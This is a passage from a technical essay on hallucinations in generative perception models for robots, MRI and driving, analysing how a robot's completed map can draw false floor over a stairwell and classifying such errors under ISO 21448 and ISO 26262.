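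Blau and Michaeli's main result concerns two qualities that buyers tend to assume go together. Distortion is the average difference between the output and the true scene. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real scenes, whether or not each one matches its own original. The best achievable combination is:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

In this formula, Δ is the error of one output, D is the largest average error allowed, and d is the gap between the distribution of real scenes and the distribution of outputs. Blau and Michaeli prove that a method at the limit can reduce its average error only by making its outputs less realistic, and vice versa. The result holds for every distortion measure Δ, so choosing a different one does not avoid the tradeoff. An algorithm could achieve perfect realism by ignoring its input and returning random real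 photographs.

The glass pane example shows how large the trade-off can be. There is a 60% chance of a surface at half a metre and a 40% chance of one at two metres. Always answering with the average, 1.1 metres, gives a mean squared error of 0.54 square metres. Drawing one of the two distances at random, in the right proportions, gives realistic answers but doubles the error to 1.08 square metres. If a method makes the best use of its data, realistic answers never more than double the mean squared error.

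Neither quality corresponds to the risk of a collision. Suppose a robot drives forward until it is 20 centimetres short of the predicted surface. Using the average gives the lowest squared error but the most collisions, because the robot hits the pane whenever there is one, which is in 60% of runs. With random draws, it hits the pane only when the pane is there and the model has drawn the wall, which is in 24% of runs. If it always assumes half a metre, it never hits anything.

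Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, restate the trade-off in terms of uncertainty. They measure the spread of a model's errors by entropy power, which is the variance when the error is one-dimensional and follows a bell curve. The information lost in the measurement sets a minimum spread, called the inherent uncertainty. They prove that if a model's output is perfectly realistic, the spread of its errors is at least twice that minimum. In their simplest example, the hidden value and the noise both follow bell curves. If both have a variance of 1, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, and perfect realism raises the error variance to 1.0.

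The loss of accuracy that comes with more realistic output also rises more steeply as the number of unknown values grows, and a robot's local map contains thousands of voxels. Scores like the FID used for SceneSense therefore need careful interpretation. They measure how closely a set of maps resembles real ones, and they can improve even as errors in individual maps grow.

### Blends of training examples

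Diffusion models can also produce outputs that could not occur anywhere. Aithal and colleagues trained one on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million new ones. Some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. More training data and more denoising steps each reduced the proportion that fell there. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell in the wider gap. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

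This happens because the network is smooth. Between two clusters, the correct denoising direction switches abruptly from one cluster to the other, but a neural network learns a gradual switch, so a sample that starts near the middle may get stuck there.

The same failure occurred with images. One model was trained on images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but it sometimes generated images with two of the same shape. Another, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, generated hands with extra or missing fingers. A depth model might similarly place a surface in mid-air at the edge of a doorway, between the frame and the wall behind it.

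These models generated images without a measurement to constrain them, so the experiments do not show how often a robot's completion model would blend in this way. Blended samples tended to fluctuate in the last denoising steps, and a filter based on that fluctuation removed over 95% of them in the artificial datasets while keeping 96% of the valid samples. The filter targets outputs unlike anything in the training data. False floor over a stairwell resembles much of that data, so there is little reason to expect the filter to remove it.

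### Relief in flat pavement

Some of the clearest laboratory evidence comes from models that estimate depth from a single colour photograph. A camera does not measure distance, so the model infers every depth value from visual cues and its prior. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) tested such models on pavement art and murals that look three-dimensional but are painted on flat or gently curved surfaces.

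The dataset contains 468 photographs, about 80% of them taken outdoors and 40% showing art on pedestrian walkways. Hand-drawn outlines mark each painting and exclude any real objects or people standing on it. Four close crops of each photograph imitate a camera with a restricted view, giving 1,872 pairs of full and cropped images. A score called DCS measures how sharply the predicted depth bends inside the outline. A flat surface should score close to zero, apart from small effects of noise and image processing.

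All 17 model versions failed the test, with scores between 460 and 2,083. In a control test, an edited image without the illusion scored about 54, while the matching illusion scored 861. In one driving scene, a leading model correctly predicted a flat road from the whole image but predicted large obstacles when given only the painted section. A robot loses surrounding context in the same way when it comes close to a surface.

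Two of the models, which generate depth by a diffusion-like process, scored 1,427 and 2,083. One ordinary network that returns a single answer scored 1,439, so hallucination also occurred outside generative models in the narrow sense.

Nguyen and colleagues also used an existing set of illusions whose true depth is known. The set can be used to compare models that infer depth with methods that measure it by matching two camera views. Error is measured in disparity, the shift of a point between the two views.

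| Method | Share of illusion area with a disparity error above 5 pixels |
|---|---|
| Five stereo-matching methods without special training | 2.6% to 6.5% |
| Three single-image models, after correcting their overall scale and offset with the true depth | 25% to 40% |
| Two networks that take several views but infer the geometry more freely | about 37% |

A painted hole and a real hole can look the same from one position, but they shift differently between two cameras. Stereo matching uses that shift, which explains most of its advantage over a single camera. It can still mismeasure mirrors, because both cameras see the same reflection, and a learned prior about what mirrors look like can help correct the measurement.

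The team also retrained one model to suppress the false relief, using 421 of the scenes and keeping 47 for testing. Its illusion score dropped by 94%, from 995 to 59. A cruder version, which retrained the model's encoder directly, lowered the score further, to 28. But the model's accuracy at judging which of two points in an ordinary photograph is closer fell to 59%, not much better than chance, compared with 96% for the preferred version.

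A model trained to ignore false bumps might also flatten real ones, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested potholes, curbs or speed bumps. For a walking robot, missing a real obstacle could be worse than detecting a false one. The benchmark is also deliberately extreme, since artists designed these pictures to deceive people. It shows that the prior can override visible evidence, but a robot in an office would encounter few such pictures.

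### Glass, mirrors and missing furniture

*Beyond RGB-D*, a survey of robot perception by Ameen and Baskaran, reports that near glass and mirrors, large depth models can produce predictions that look plausible but do not match the real geometry. It also describes mapping software that mistakes a reflection for a real object and adds a duplicate room to the map. This mapping error starts with a misleading measurement, so strictly it is not a hallucination, but a completion model that receives the map may add furniture and floor to the duplicate room.

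Part of the problem is that a depth image stores one distance per pixel, but a line of sight through a window meets two surfaces, the pane and whatever is behind it. Ameen and Baskaran point out that the correct distance depends on the task. A robot driving down a corridor needs the distance to the pane, while a robot arm reaching around the pane may need the distance to the object behind it. A model that reports only the farther distance may therefore be correct for the arm but omit an obstacle in the driving robot's path.

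The evidence about completed shapes and rooms is mostly average scores. The scores for Wave-Former's objects and RISE's furniture show that some shapes were wrong, but not whether a whole chair was missing or every chair was slightly too wide.

### Tumours added and removed

Medical imaging has a longer record of hallucinations because doctors can often compare a reconstructed scan with a fuller one of the same patient. In an early demonstration, Cohen, Luck and Honari trained networks to convert one type of brain MRI image into another and varied the share of training images that contained tumours (*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, 2018).

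The experiment used 1,400 simulated brain slices for training and 300 for testing. The team trained 33 models, using three training methods at eleven proportions of tumour images from 0% to 100%. A separate classifier then judged whether each converted image showed a tumour. One of the methods, CycleGAN, is a generative method that learns to make its outputs resemble a target collection. As the share of tumour images in that collection rose, the classifier diagnosed tumours in a larger share of CycleGAN's outputs. The network removed tumours from sick patients' scans when the target images were all healthy, and added tumours to healthy scans when the target images all had them.

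The classifier was only 80% accurate, and the researchers called the most extreme examples a caricature. Still, the pattern across the models is hard to explain except by the training data. A plain network trained on absolute error (L1 loss) showed the least bias, but it also failed on tumours when its training data contained none. This failure is the most similar to the stairwell example, because a model can leave out things absent from its training data even if its training method isn't generative.

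The task in the 2020 fastMRI challenge was closer to image completion than image conversion was, since in conversion the scanner had measured every part of the brain in some form. An MRI scanner builds an image from many successive measurements, and skipping three-quarters of them makes the scan about four times faster. The contestants' networks had to reconstruct the full image from the remaining measurements.

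According to *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020), eight groups made 19 submissions, and six radiologists compared the finalists' images with the full scans. They found several kinds of false structure:

- One network, working at fourfold speed, drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because of distortion from surgical staples.
- Another, at eightfold speed, added a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft.
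- In other cases, networks turned an abnormality into something that looked like a normal fold or vessel.

The last of these may be the worst for a patient, because the image then gives the doctor no reason to look again. A robot's perception model makes the same kind of error when it draws floor over a hole.

The organisers ranked submissions by SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images are. SSIM agreed well with the radiologists' overall preferences, and the finalist with the highest SSIM also received their best rating in 16 of 18 cases. But *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review of the field, reports that many of the top-performing models had hallucinated and that SSIM did not reflect this. A false vessel occupies only a few pixels, so it barely changes a score that covers the whole image, and a team could choose the best model by such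 a score while learning almost nothing about its hallucinations.

### What happened when hospitals adopted the technique

Faster MRI reconstruction has since become a commercial product, so some evidence now comes from patients as well as from competitions. *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use* (Haller et al., 2025) reviewed 93 published studies of tools already cleared in the United States or Europe. Nearly all assessed general image quality, but only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions, where a hallucination would be easiest to miss and could be serious.

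The review describes a patient whose standard brain scan revealed several probable small metastases (secondary tumours). They seemed to have disappeared in a follow-up scan accelerated with a commercial AI tool, but a later standard scan showed they were still there. The radiologists took care to rule out small differences in slice position as the explanation. This is good evidence that the accelerated scan missed real lesions, though a single case can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the shorter scan it processed.

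In another case, an accelerated scan of a patient's spine showed an irregularity that might have been a tumour, but a standard scan several days later looked normal. Haller et al. suggest that the shortened scan may have changed how moving spinal fluid appears, in which case the AI did not create the irregularity.

They judge that hallucinations are probably rare at the two- to fourfold acceleration that most commercial tools use, but say the question remains poorly investigated. In experiments above 24-fold acceleration, even obvious disease could fade from the image. Two of the seven authors declare interests in medical AI companies, which could bias their judgment that hallucinations are probably rare.

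Iagaru and colleagues quote a less reassuring study of Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction product. It found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated image sequences, although 94.5% were of good or fair quality overall. Some of the artifacts looked like possible disease, but other images of the same patients confirmed that no lesion was there. "Artifact" covers much more than hallucination, so the two assessments do not directly contradict each other, but they show how much an estimate can depend on the definition and on how closely someone looks.

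Radiologists have some protection against these errors because they can check whether a suspicious spot appears in neighbouring slices or other types of image, and they can order another scan. But they usually lack the best comparison, a standard scan, because the accelerated scan normally replaces it. The four-legged robot has even less protection, because it may have to step on the predicted floor before its lidar can measure it.

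### Incidents on the road

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey by two researchers at the robotaxi company Zoox, lists hallucination among the obstacles to deploying large perception models. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) argues that a chatbot's false output generally stays on the screen, while the same kind of error in a machine can injure someone. These are reasons to expect accidents, but evidence that hallucination has caused one has to come from investigations.

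Two investigations by the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, show how difficult it is to establish that a perception system hallucinated. One, opened in February 2022, covered about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars and followed 354 complaints in nine months that cars using driver assistance had braked unexpectedly. People often call this phantom braking. The software might have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, but it might also have misread a real shadow or bridge, reacted to a real vehicle in the next lane, or applied the wrong speed limit. The complaints are evidence that the cars braked, but hallucination was only a suspected cause when the inquiry opened.

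In October 2024 the agency opened another inquiry, covering about 2.4 million Teslas. It followed four crashes in which cars using Full Self-Driving software had entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. Tesla's system relies on cameras, so glare or dust can leave it without data on part of the road. If the software then represented the hidden stretch as clear road, it hallucinated free space. If it detected the loss of visibility and kept driving, the fault was in the driving decision. If the pedestrian was faintly visible and the software failed to detect them, it was an ordinary missed detection. The crash looks the same from outside in all three cases, and the facts that prompted the inquiry are not enough to determine which one occurred.

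Those facts do not establish that a generative model was involved in either set of events. Both inquiries concern learned perception in a broad sense, and counting them as known failures of generative completion would be a mistake.

Laboratory studies cannot show whether completed data have already contributed to an injury. The depth models in the pavement-art test processed stored photographs, so nobody could have been hurt. To trace an injury to completed data, an investigator would need a record of which values a sensor measured, which a model supplied, and which the planner used. The four-legged robot's merged map does not keep that record, so after a fall an investigator could not tell from the map whether the lidar had ever observed the spot where the robot stepped.

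## Is a hallucination a functional insufficiency?

Suppose the four-legged robot falls into a stairwell that its map showed as floor, and an investigator finds the lidar, processor and code all working. The remedy depends on what kind of safety problem caused the fall. Engineers usually guard against a broken part by detecting the failure or fitting a spare. Neither would have helped here, because nothing was broken and a second working computer running SceneSense on the same readings would be just as likely to map the stairwell as floor.

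### From insufficiency to harm

ISO (2022) wrote ISO 21448 as a general framework for arguing that a vehicle's functions are safe even when nothing in them has failed. It is meant for functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand the surroundings, such as automatic emergency braking. Its central term, functional insufficiency, covers two kinds of shortcoming:

- An **insufficiency of specification** is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, the specification of an adaptive cruise control doesn't fully define the following distance, so the car gets too close to the vehicle in front.
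- A **performance insufficiency** is a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as the limited range of a sensor.

In both cases a triggering condition has to activate the shortcoming. Until someone establishes that this can happen, ISO calls the insufficiency "potential".

Applied to the robot, ISO's chain of cause and effect goes like this:

1. The completion model cannot tell floor from an open stairwell in the blind zone. This is the functional insufficiency.
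2. The robot starts up beside an open stairwell, which is the triggering condition.
3. The model puts floor in the map where there is none. ISO calls a result like this an output insufficiency.
4. The planner routes the robot across the false floor and the robot steps over the edge, which is hazardous behaviour by the robot as a whole.
5. If somebody is on the stairs below, the fall can injure them.

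Strictly speaking, a hallucination is an output insufficiency, and the functional insufficiency is the lasting limitation that causes it. Engineers who correct one hallucinated patch of floor in one building remove that hallucination but leave the limitation in place.

ISO also distinguishes insufficiencies that lead to hazardous behaviour directly from those that do so only in combination with others. If the planner uses the completed map without checking it, the model's limitation is enough on its own. If a sensor in each foot could also detect edges and stop the robot, the model's limitation would lead to hazardous behaviour only in combination with an insufficiency in that sensor.

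In its overview of hazard causes, ISO assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448, but an engineer still has to work out whether a particular false output came from such an insufficiency.

### What counts as a fault

ISO 26262 is the companion standard for broken or defective systems in road vehicles. According to *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), it defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause part of a vehicle to fail. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a fault leads to an error and the error to a failure. Some faults are random, such as a memory chip that goes bad. Others, including all software faults, are systematic, meaning they come from a mistake in the design or specification. The standard does not cover how well a system performs when it works as designed.

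The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 depends on how broadly "design intent" is read. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite ISO 26262's definition of malfunctioning behaviour, which includes "unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". Nobody intended the robot to walk into a stairwell, so on a broad reading the false floor is a malfunction. But that reading makes almost every accident a malfunction and leaves almost nothing for ISO 21448 to cover. Koopman and Widen also point out that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that a system will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. That fits a narrower reading, in which a system malfunctions when it departs from what its designers specified.

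ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two apart because they call for different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers then have to keep two sets of analyses and documents consistent, and that ISO 26262 gives them no way to validate a safety concept when sensor readings are noisy. The complaint about workload seems fair, but the false floor is a good example of why ISO separates them, because a memory test and a comparison of the code with its specification could both find nothing wrong.

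### The argument, premise by premise

When SceneSense draws floor over a stairwell, its program may have run as written and the lidar may have worked as designed. If so, nothing was broken, which is the first reason to treat the false floor as the product of a functional insufficiency.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how a faulty component can make a car's perception system register something that isn't there, and pairs each type of hallucination with faults that might plausibly cause it. Faults can cause hallucinations, but the paper's method inserts false perceptions into the data sent to the car's control software, so it works just as well for hallucinations that no fault produced.

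A harder objection is that the training data may itself be faulty. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts flaws in the training set, the learning algorithm and the network's layout as faults specific to machine learning. If a model's training maps contained no open stairwells, one could call the training set defective and the false floor the result of a fault. But that analysis came out two years before ISO's first document on SOTIF, when there was no separate category for such flaws. Today the answer depends on the data specification. If it required 500 open stairwells and the team collected none, the training set departed from its specification, which looks like a systematic fault. If it didn't mention stairwells because nobody had thought of them, the specification itself was insufficient, even though the training set met it.

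The next premise is that the false output contributes to hazardous behaviour, but many hallucinations don't. A false patch of floor behind a cabinet is harmless if the robot never goes there. The same model might therefore have a functional insufficiency in a walking robot but only a potential one in a wheeled robot that uses the map just to avoid obstacles.

The kind of insufficiency depends on what the specification required. If it required the correct floor height, the model failed to meet it, and the limitation is a performance insufficiency. If it required only a plausible floor, the model met it by generating ordinary carpet over a stairwell. The robot still fell, so the insufficiency is in the specification. ISO includes the requirements derived for individual components in "specification", so the flaw may be a single line in the document that describes the completion model.

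ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the intended functionality, so a manufacturer cannot defend an occasional false floor under that standard by arguing that it is normal for this technology. The argument would help the manufacturer claim that the robot had no fault, because ISO's definition of intended behaviour takes into account the inherent limits of the components and technology used.

### A requirement that no model can meet

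No model can guarantee the correct floor height in the blind zone, rather than just a plausible one, because a level floor and a stairwell can give identical readings.

Achey and colleagues suggest retraining SceneSense on available online datasets to handle more varied environments. This might well improve its guesses where the surroundings contain evidence of stairs, but it would not help where the readings contain no such evidence.

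Calling the false floor a performance insufficiency in such a case is accurate but misleading, because it suggests that a better model would solve the problem. The specification requires the model to output information that its input does not contain. It is more useful to diagnose an insufficiency of specification, combined with a performance insufficiency in the lidar, whose field of view is too limited for the job. Engineers can fix these by changing what the specification requires of the model and adding a sensor that covers the floor.

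A developer could instead specify a success rate, for example that the model must be correct on 99.9% of unmeasured patches. If floor is 999 times as likely as a stairwell, as in the earlier example, a model that always draws floor meets this requirement. But a robot that starts up beside ten unmeasured patches a day would then have false floor next to it about once every 100 days. The success rate also depends more on the buildings than on the model. On a construction site full of open shafts, it would drop even though nobody had changed the software. A success rate might be good enough for a gripper that sometimes knocks over a box, but it is a weak basis for certifying a robot that may fall on someone.

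### The pedestrian between parked cars

Automotive engineers have analysed a similar problem. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) examines a hypothetical case in which an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian, hidden between two of them, is about to step into the road.

They begin with behaviour and leave the cause open. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time, the hazardous event is the collision, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. Only then do they look for causes in the terms of ISO 21448:

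| Term | Occluded pedestrian, from Nolte and colleagues | Equivalent for the blind-zone robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do | The robot cannot determine whether unmeasured floor exists |
| Insufficiency of specification | The specification leaves out hidden areas that may contain pedestrians | The specification leaves out unmeasured areas that may contain a drop |
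| Triggering condition | A pedestrian is present in a hidden area | An open stairwell is present in the blind zone |

Nolte and colleagues propose adding hidden areas to the specification of the car's world model and requiring the car to be able to respond to hidden road users. If the car uses machine learning for perception and decisions, its training data must also contain labelled hidden areas. They stress that the original cause, an incomplete description of the environment, does not depend on whether the car uses AI.

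The same is mostly true of the robot, which would have a blind zone under any software. But generative completion makes it harder to compensate for that zone. A car that represents the space between two parked vans as "hidden" can slow down as it passes. If a completion model has already filled that space with empty road, the car has no hidden area to respond to. Labels in the training data wouldn't prevent this by themselves, since they can teach a model where the gaps are without showing it what is in them. The map also has to keep those gaps labeled as hidden.

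### Two requirements for the blind-zone robot

The difference shows up in how a developer words the requirement. Here is a poor one:

> The completion model shall supply a plausible floor surface for every unmeasured patch within three metres of the robot.

Carpet drawn over an open stairwell meets this requirement, so a tester would have no grounds for failing the robot that fell. A better one might read:

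> The map shall record, for every patch of floor, whether a sensor has measured it and how long ago. The map may contain predicted floor if it marks that floor as predicted. The robot shall not step on a patch unless a sensor has measured floor there within the last 60 seconds.

The 60 seconds are only an example, but the software can work out everything else in this version from its own records. Those records show which patches the lidar has hit, even when the software has no way to determine what is in the others. Engineers can therefore build and test the feature.

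The better version also relies on measurement instead of naming hazards such as stairwells. Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 21448 for presuming that developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before they deploy a system. A requirement that listed stairwells, loading docks and inspection pits would leave out the floor panel that a worker lifted this morning. The better version covers all of these hazards, except a panel lifted within the 60 seconds after the lidar last measured it.

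Parts of this already exist. *Omnidirectional Humanoid Locomotion on Stairs via Unsafe Stepping Penalty* (2026) describes a two-legged robot's lidar map, which keeps earlier measurements of places the sensor can no longer see and lowers the confidence assigned to them over time. Even when the floor under the robot is out of sight, the stored values come from measurements.

The four-legged robot has no earlier measurements at start-up, so under the better requirement it could not start walking on its own, although it could with SceneSense. An operator would have to guide it for the first few metres, or the manufacturer would have to add a floor sensor. Gaps in the map can also produce poor routes. In one of Achey and colleagues' runs, a hole in the map of a classroom made the robot plan a loop back on itself, which left it badly placed to continue exploring. A robot that does not rely on predicted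 floor would probably plan such routes more often.

### Bugs, bad memory and random seeds

So far the model has hallucinated while everything worked, but a false patch of floor can also result from a fault.

If an indexing mistake shifts the observed values by one voxel when SceneSense re-imposes them, the edge of a real drop also moves by one voxel, and the map gains a strip of floor in mid-air. The strip fits Jin and colleagues' definition of a hallucination, since it looks meaningful and the measurement did not justify it. But the bug is a systematic fault because it makes the software depart from its specification, and code review or testing could find it.

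Corruption of a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is also a fault. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* classes a neuron that randomly changes its connection as a conventional fault in the software running the network. In a common 32-bit number format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. That change would probably produce obvious nonsense, but a smaller one might produce a believable floor that isn't there. The software can catch either change by comparing a checksum of the stored weights with one recorded at release. This check can't detect hallucinations caused by training, because the weights are the same as they were at release.

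Given the same readings, SceneSense may draw floor with one random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) and a hole with another. The designers chose a model that samples, so this variation is not a defect, though engineers used to conventional software might take it for one. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) places non-deterministic behaviour of machine learning within the scope of SOTIF. The variation would be a fault if the designers had specified a fixed seed and the software ignored it. Fixing the seed makes a hallucination easier to reproduce in the laboratory, but if that seed produces a false floor, it will do so on every run with the same readings.

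An investigator therefore cannot classify a hallucination from the output alone. The same strip of false floor might come from a bug, a damaged memory chip or a model running without a fault. To tell these apart, the investigator needs the software version, the weights, the random seed and the sensor readings from the time of the fall.

### Errors that build up over time

ISO's causal model, which links a triggering condition to an output insufficiency and then to hazardous behaviour, also offers little help when the danger depends on the sequence of errors. If a car's detector misses a stopped vehicle in one camera frame, the car can compensate by braking slightly harder a moment later. But if the detector keeps making the same error during the approach, the car hits the vehicle.

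One proposed remedy is to describe the hazardous pattern explicitly, for example as the total time that the detector misses an obstacle on the approach, whether in one stretch or several. The analyst works backwards from the whole vehicle's dangerous behaviour to the error patterns that would cause it, and can then derive an upper limit on how often a component may produce them. The case study for this method was an automated speed control for cars, so applying it to completed maps would be new.

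It does suit the robot's map. In the earlier example, three predictions of floor brought a voxel's probability to 0.77. Suppose the planner accepts anything above 0.75 as floor. One or two false predictions are harmless, but the third makes the planner treat the voxel as passable. The hazardous pattern is three more predictions of floor than of a hole before the robot arrives.

It is easy to set the wrong limit on that pattern by treating successive predictions as independent. They use nearly the same readings, so a model that was wrong once is likely to be wrong again. If the model draws false floor at a certain spot 10% of the time, three false predictions in a row would happen 0.1% of the time if predictions were independent, but the true figure could be anywhere up to 10%. The false floor also stays in the map after those predictions, until contrary readings remove it.

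### Borrowing a standard written for cars

ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 do not formally apply to the four-legged robot, because both cover series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. A robot manufacturer can still use the reasoning in ISO 21448, but a claim to conform to it would mean little. Other standards and laws do apply to robots.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, nevertheless treat ISO 21448 as a standard for autonomous systems in general. They use its terms to organise a search for obstacle layouts that expose weaknesses in a simulated system's navigation. Language models propose and criticise the layouts.

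Most of the definitions still apply if "vehicle" is replaced with "robot". ISO's method for deciding how much risk is acceptable applies less well. One of its examples derives a reasonable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics, and walking robots have no obvious equivalent. The pairing with ISO 26262 also has to change, because a robot manufacturer will normally work with the functional safety standards for machinery.

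ISO marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The draft's stated scope is still limited to series-production road vehicles. ISO is also revising the vocabulary of ISO 26262 and closed the comment period on a working draft on 3 March 2026. ISO 21448 takes many of its terms from that vocabulary, so a new definition of "fault" could change what each standard covers.

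ISO 6135, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, is the closest thing to an official extension beyond cars. It is at the committee-draft stage and would apply similar principles to machines such as excavators. It would seem to cover an excavator that fills in missing data about the ground hidden behind its bucket if those data affect how the machine moves, but not a display that only helps the operator see.

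The draft also excludes machines that keep learning in operation, such as a robot whose model updates itself every night from the day's maps. The manufacturer of such a machine would have to look elsewhere for guidance. The exclusion would not apply to SceneSense, because its training ends before the robot starts work.

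## What counts as the triggering condition of a hallucination?

Glare from a low sun can wash out part of a camera's picture and hide a pedestrian standing there. Engineers can define this triggering condition and test it. The date, time, place and direction of travel determine where the sun is relative to the lens, so a developer might define the condition as a sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 15 degrees of the car's heading. A tester can recreate it with a strong lamp and a dummy, and count how often the car brakes. The glare also appears in the picture as a patch of saturated pixels.

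Once engineers have named a condition, they can measure its effect. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) treats rain and distance as candidate triggering conditions for networks that detect cars in lidar scans. In one public dataset, 33% of detections were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. Distance had a larger effect, with errors in 19% of nearby detections and 51% of those more than about 21 metres away.

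They also tested a filter that rejects uncertain detections. With one setting, an average of 9% of accepted detections were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain, even though the uncertainty score separated right from wrong detections about equally well in both. The rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not explain the whole increase. Still, a developer cannot assume that a setting chosen in one condition will work in another.

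### Three things that have to coincide

The four-legged robot has a gap in its data every time it starts up. If the gap alone were the triggering condition, every start-up would count, including all those in which the robot walks safely across ordinary floor. A hazardous completion error needs three things at once:

- The sensors have not measured part of the scene.
- That part differs from what the model's prior makes likely.
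- The planner relies on the values the model filled in there.

The robot falls only when an open stairwell lies in the sensor's blind zone and on the robot's route. If someone covers the stairwell with boards, the predicted floor is correct. If a second sensor covers the blind zone, the model has nothing to fill in. If the robot's route leads the other way, the false floor stays in the map but does no harm.

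ISO's "triggering condition" is a condition of the scenario, while the blind zone and the planner's rules are part of the robot's design. But the scenario has to be described in relation to that design. "An open stairwell" is too broad, because a stairwell in full view of the lidar triggers nothing. "An open drop inside the blind zone and on the robot's route" is specific enough to test.

The list of triggering conditions also depends on the training data. An open shaft can trigger a hallucination in a model trained on offices, but perhaps not in one trained on building sites, which might instead add holes to intact corridor floors. Retraining can therefore add or remove triggering conditions even if the robot, its sensors and the building stay the same.

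The three parts are also not independent. A planner that looks for the shortest route may choose a patch of false floor because it offers a shortcut, so an analyst who multiplies the chance of a stairwell by the chance that a random route crosses it could underestimate the risk.

### Conditions that show in the input

For some conditions, the model's input contains evidence that something is unusual. The size of the gap is the simplest example, because software can count the unknown voxels around the robot. A start-up with 85% of those voxels unknown would stand out against the average of 59% that Achey and colleagues measured in one building. Glass often leaves evidence too, such as a rectangle of missing depth inside a metal frame.

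An input may also be out of distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. *REASAN* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that fell when a small box on a long rod approached it quickly from behind. The training simulation contained no small overhanging objects, and the lidar performs poorly with fast motion, so either could have contributed. In *Omni-Perception* (2025), a robot's software treated dense grass beside a narrow path as a dangerous obstacle, and the mission failed after the robot was forced into the grass. Both robots failed at obstacle avoidance, but unfamiliar input could also cause errors in a completion model.

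Whether a check can detect a triggering condition depends on the data it receives. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a colour picture of a floor with a map built from lidar data. A box stood out in both. The picture also clearly showed a bottle, a phone and a water spill, but in the map the bottle was hard to tell from noise, and the phone and the spill did not appear.

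Software can also discard evidence that a sensor has collected. The system in *Omni-Perception* averages distant lidar points, which can erase a thin rod before the network can react to it.

### Conditions that the input hides

Because an open stairwell in the blind zone can give the same readings as sound floor, no detector that works only from those readings can tell the two apart, whether it is a simple threshold, a second neural network or a comparison of repeated predictions. The same input gives the same verdict or, if the detector uses random numbers, the same probability of an alarm:

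P(alarm | stairwell) = P(alarm | floor)

If the detector raises a false alarm in 1% of the corridors that give these readings, it will also catch only 1% of the stairwells that give them. Setting it to catch 90% of those stairwells would also make it stop the robot in 90% of those corridors.

Real readings contain noise, so two scenes can be indistinguishable without matching perfectly. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a model whose output is consistent with its input can add a false detail d to a scene x only if

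‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

where f is the measurement process and ε is the limit on the noise. Suppose a single distance reading can be off by up to 2 centimetres. Surfaces at 2.00 and 2.03 metres could then both give a reading of 2.015, and no method could tell from that reading which one was there.

*The troublesome kernel* (2020) explains why training a model on both corridors and stairwells does not make it reliable when the sensor barely registers the difference between them. A method that recovers both scenes well becomes unstable, and some inputs then produce false positives and others false negatives.

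Software can still identify which parts of an output are guesses. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) splits a reconstructed scan into a component that the measurements determine reliably and a "null" component that needs a prior. Like this split, marking unmeasured floor in the robot's map identifies a guess without showing whether it is wrong.

Hidden conditions also cause trouble for formal definitions. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, define a triggering condition as a region of the model's inputs x in which the probability of error exceeds a threshold δ:

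p(error | x) > δ

The corridor and the stairwell produce the same input x. At the earlier odds of 999 to 1, a model that always draws floor has an error probability of 0.1% for that input. With a threshold of 1%, there would be no triggering condition under the definition, although the model is wrong every time there is a stairwell. Moustafa and colleagues also describe operating conditions by properties such as weather and distance. An analyst could add "unmeasured drop present" to those properties and calculate the error probability separately for scenes with such a drop.

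A tester can know about a condition that is hidden from the robot, such as the location of a stairwell. The robot in *REASAN* avoided obstacles as low as 0.34 metres but not one 0.3 metres high, which its head-mounted lidar could not detect. Tests with obstacles of different heights can locate the edge of such a blind zone to within a few centimetres.

### Conditions inside the model

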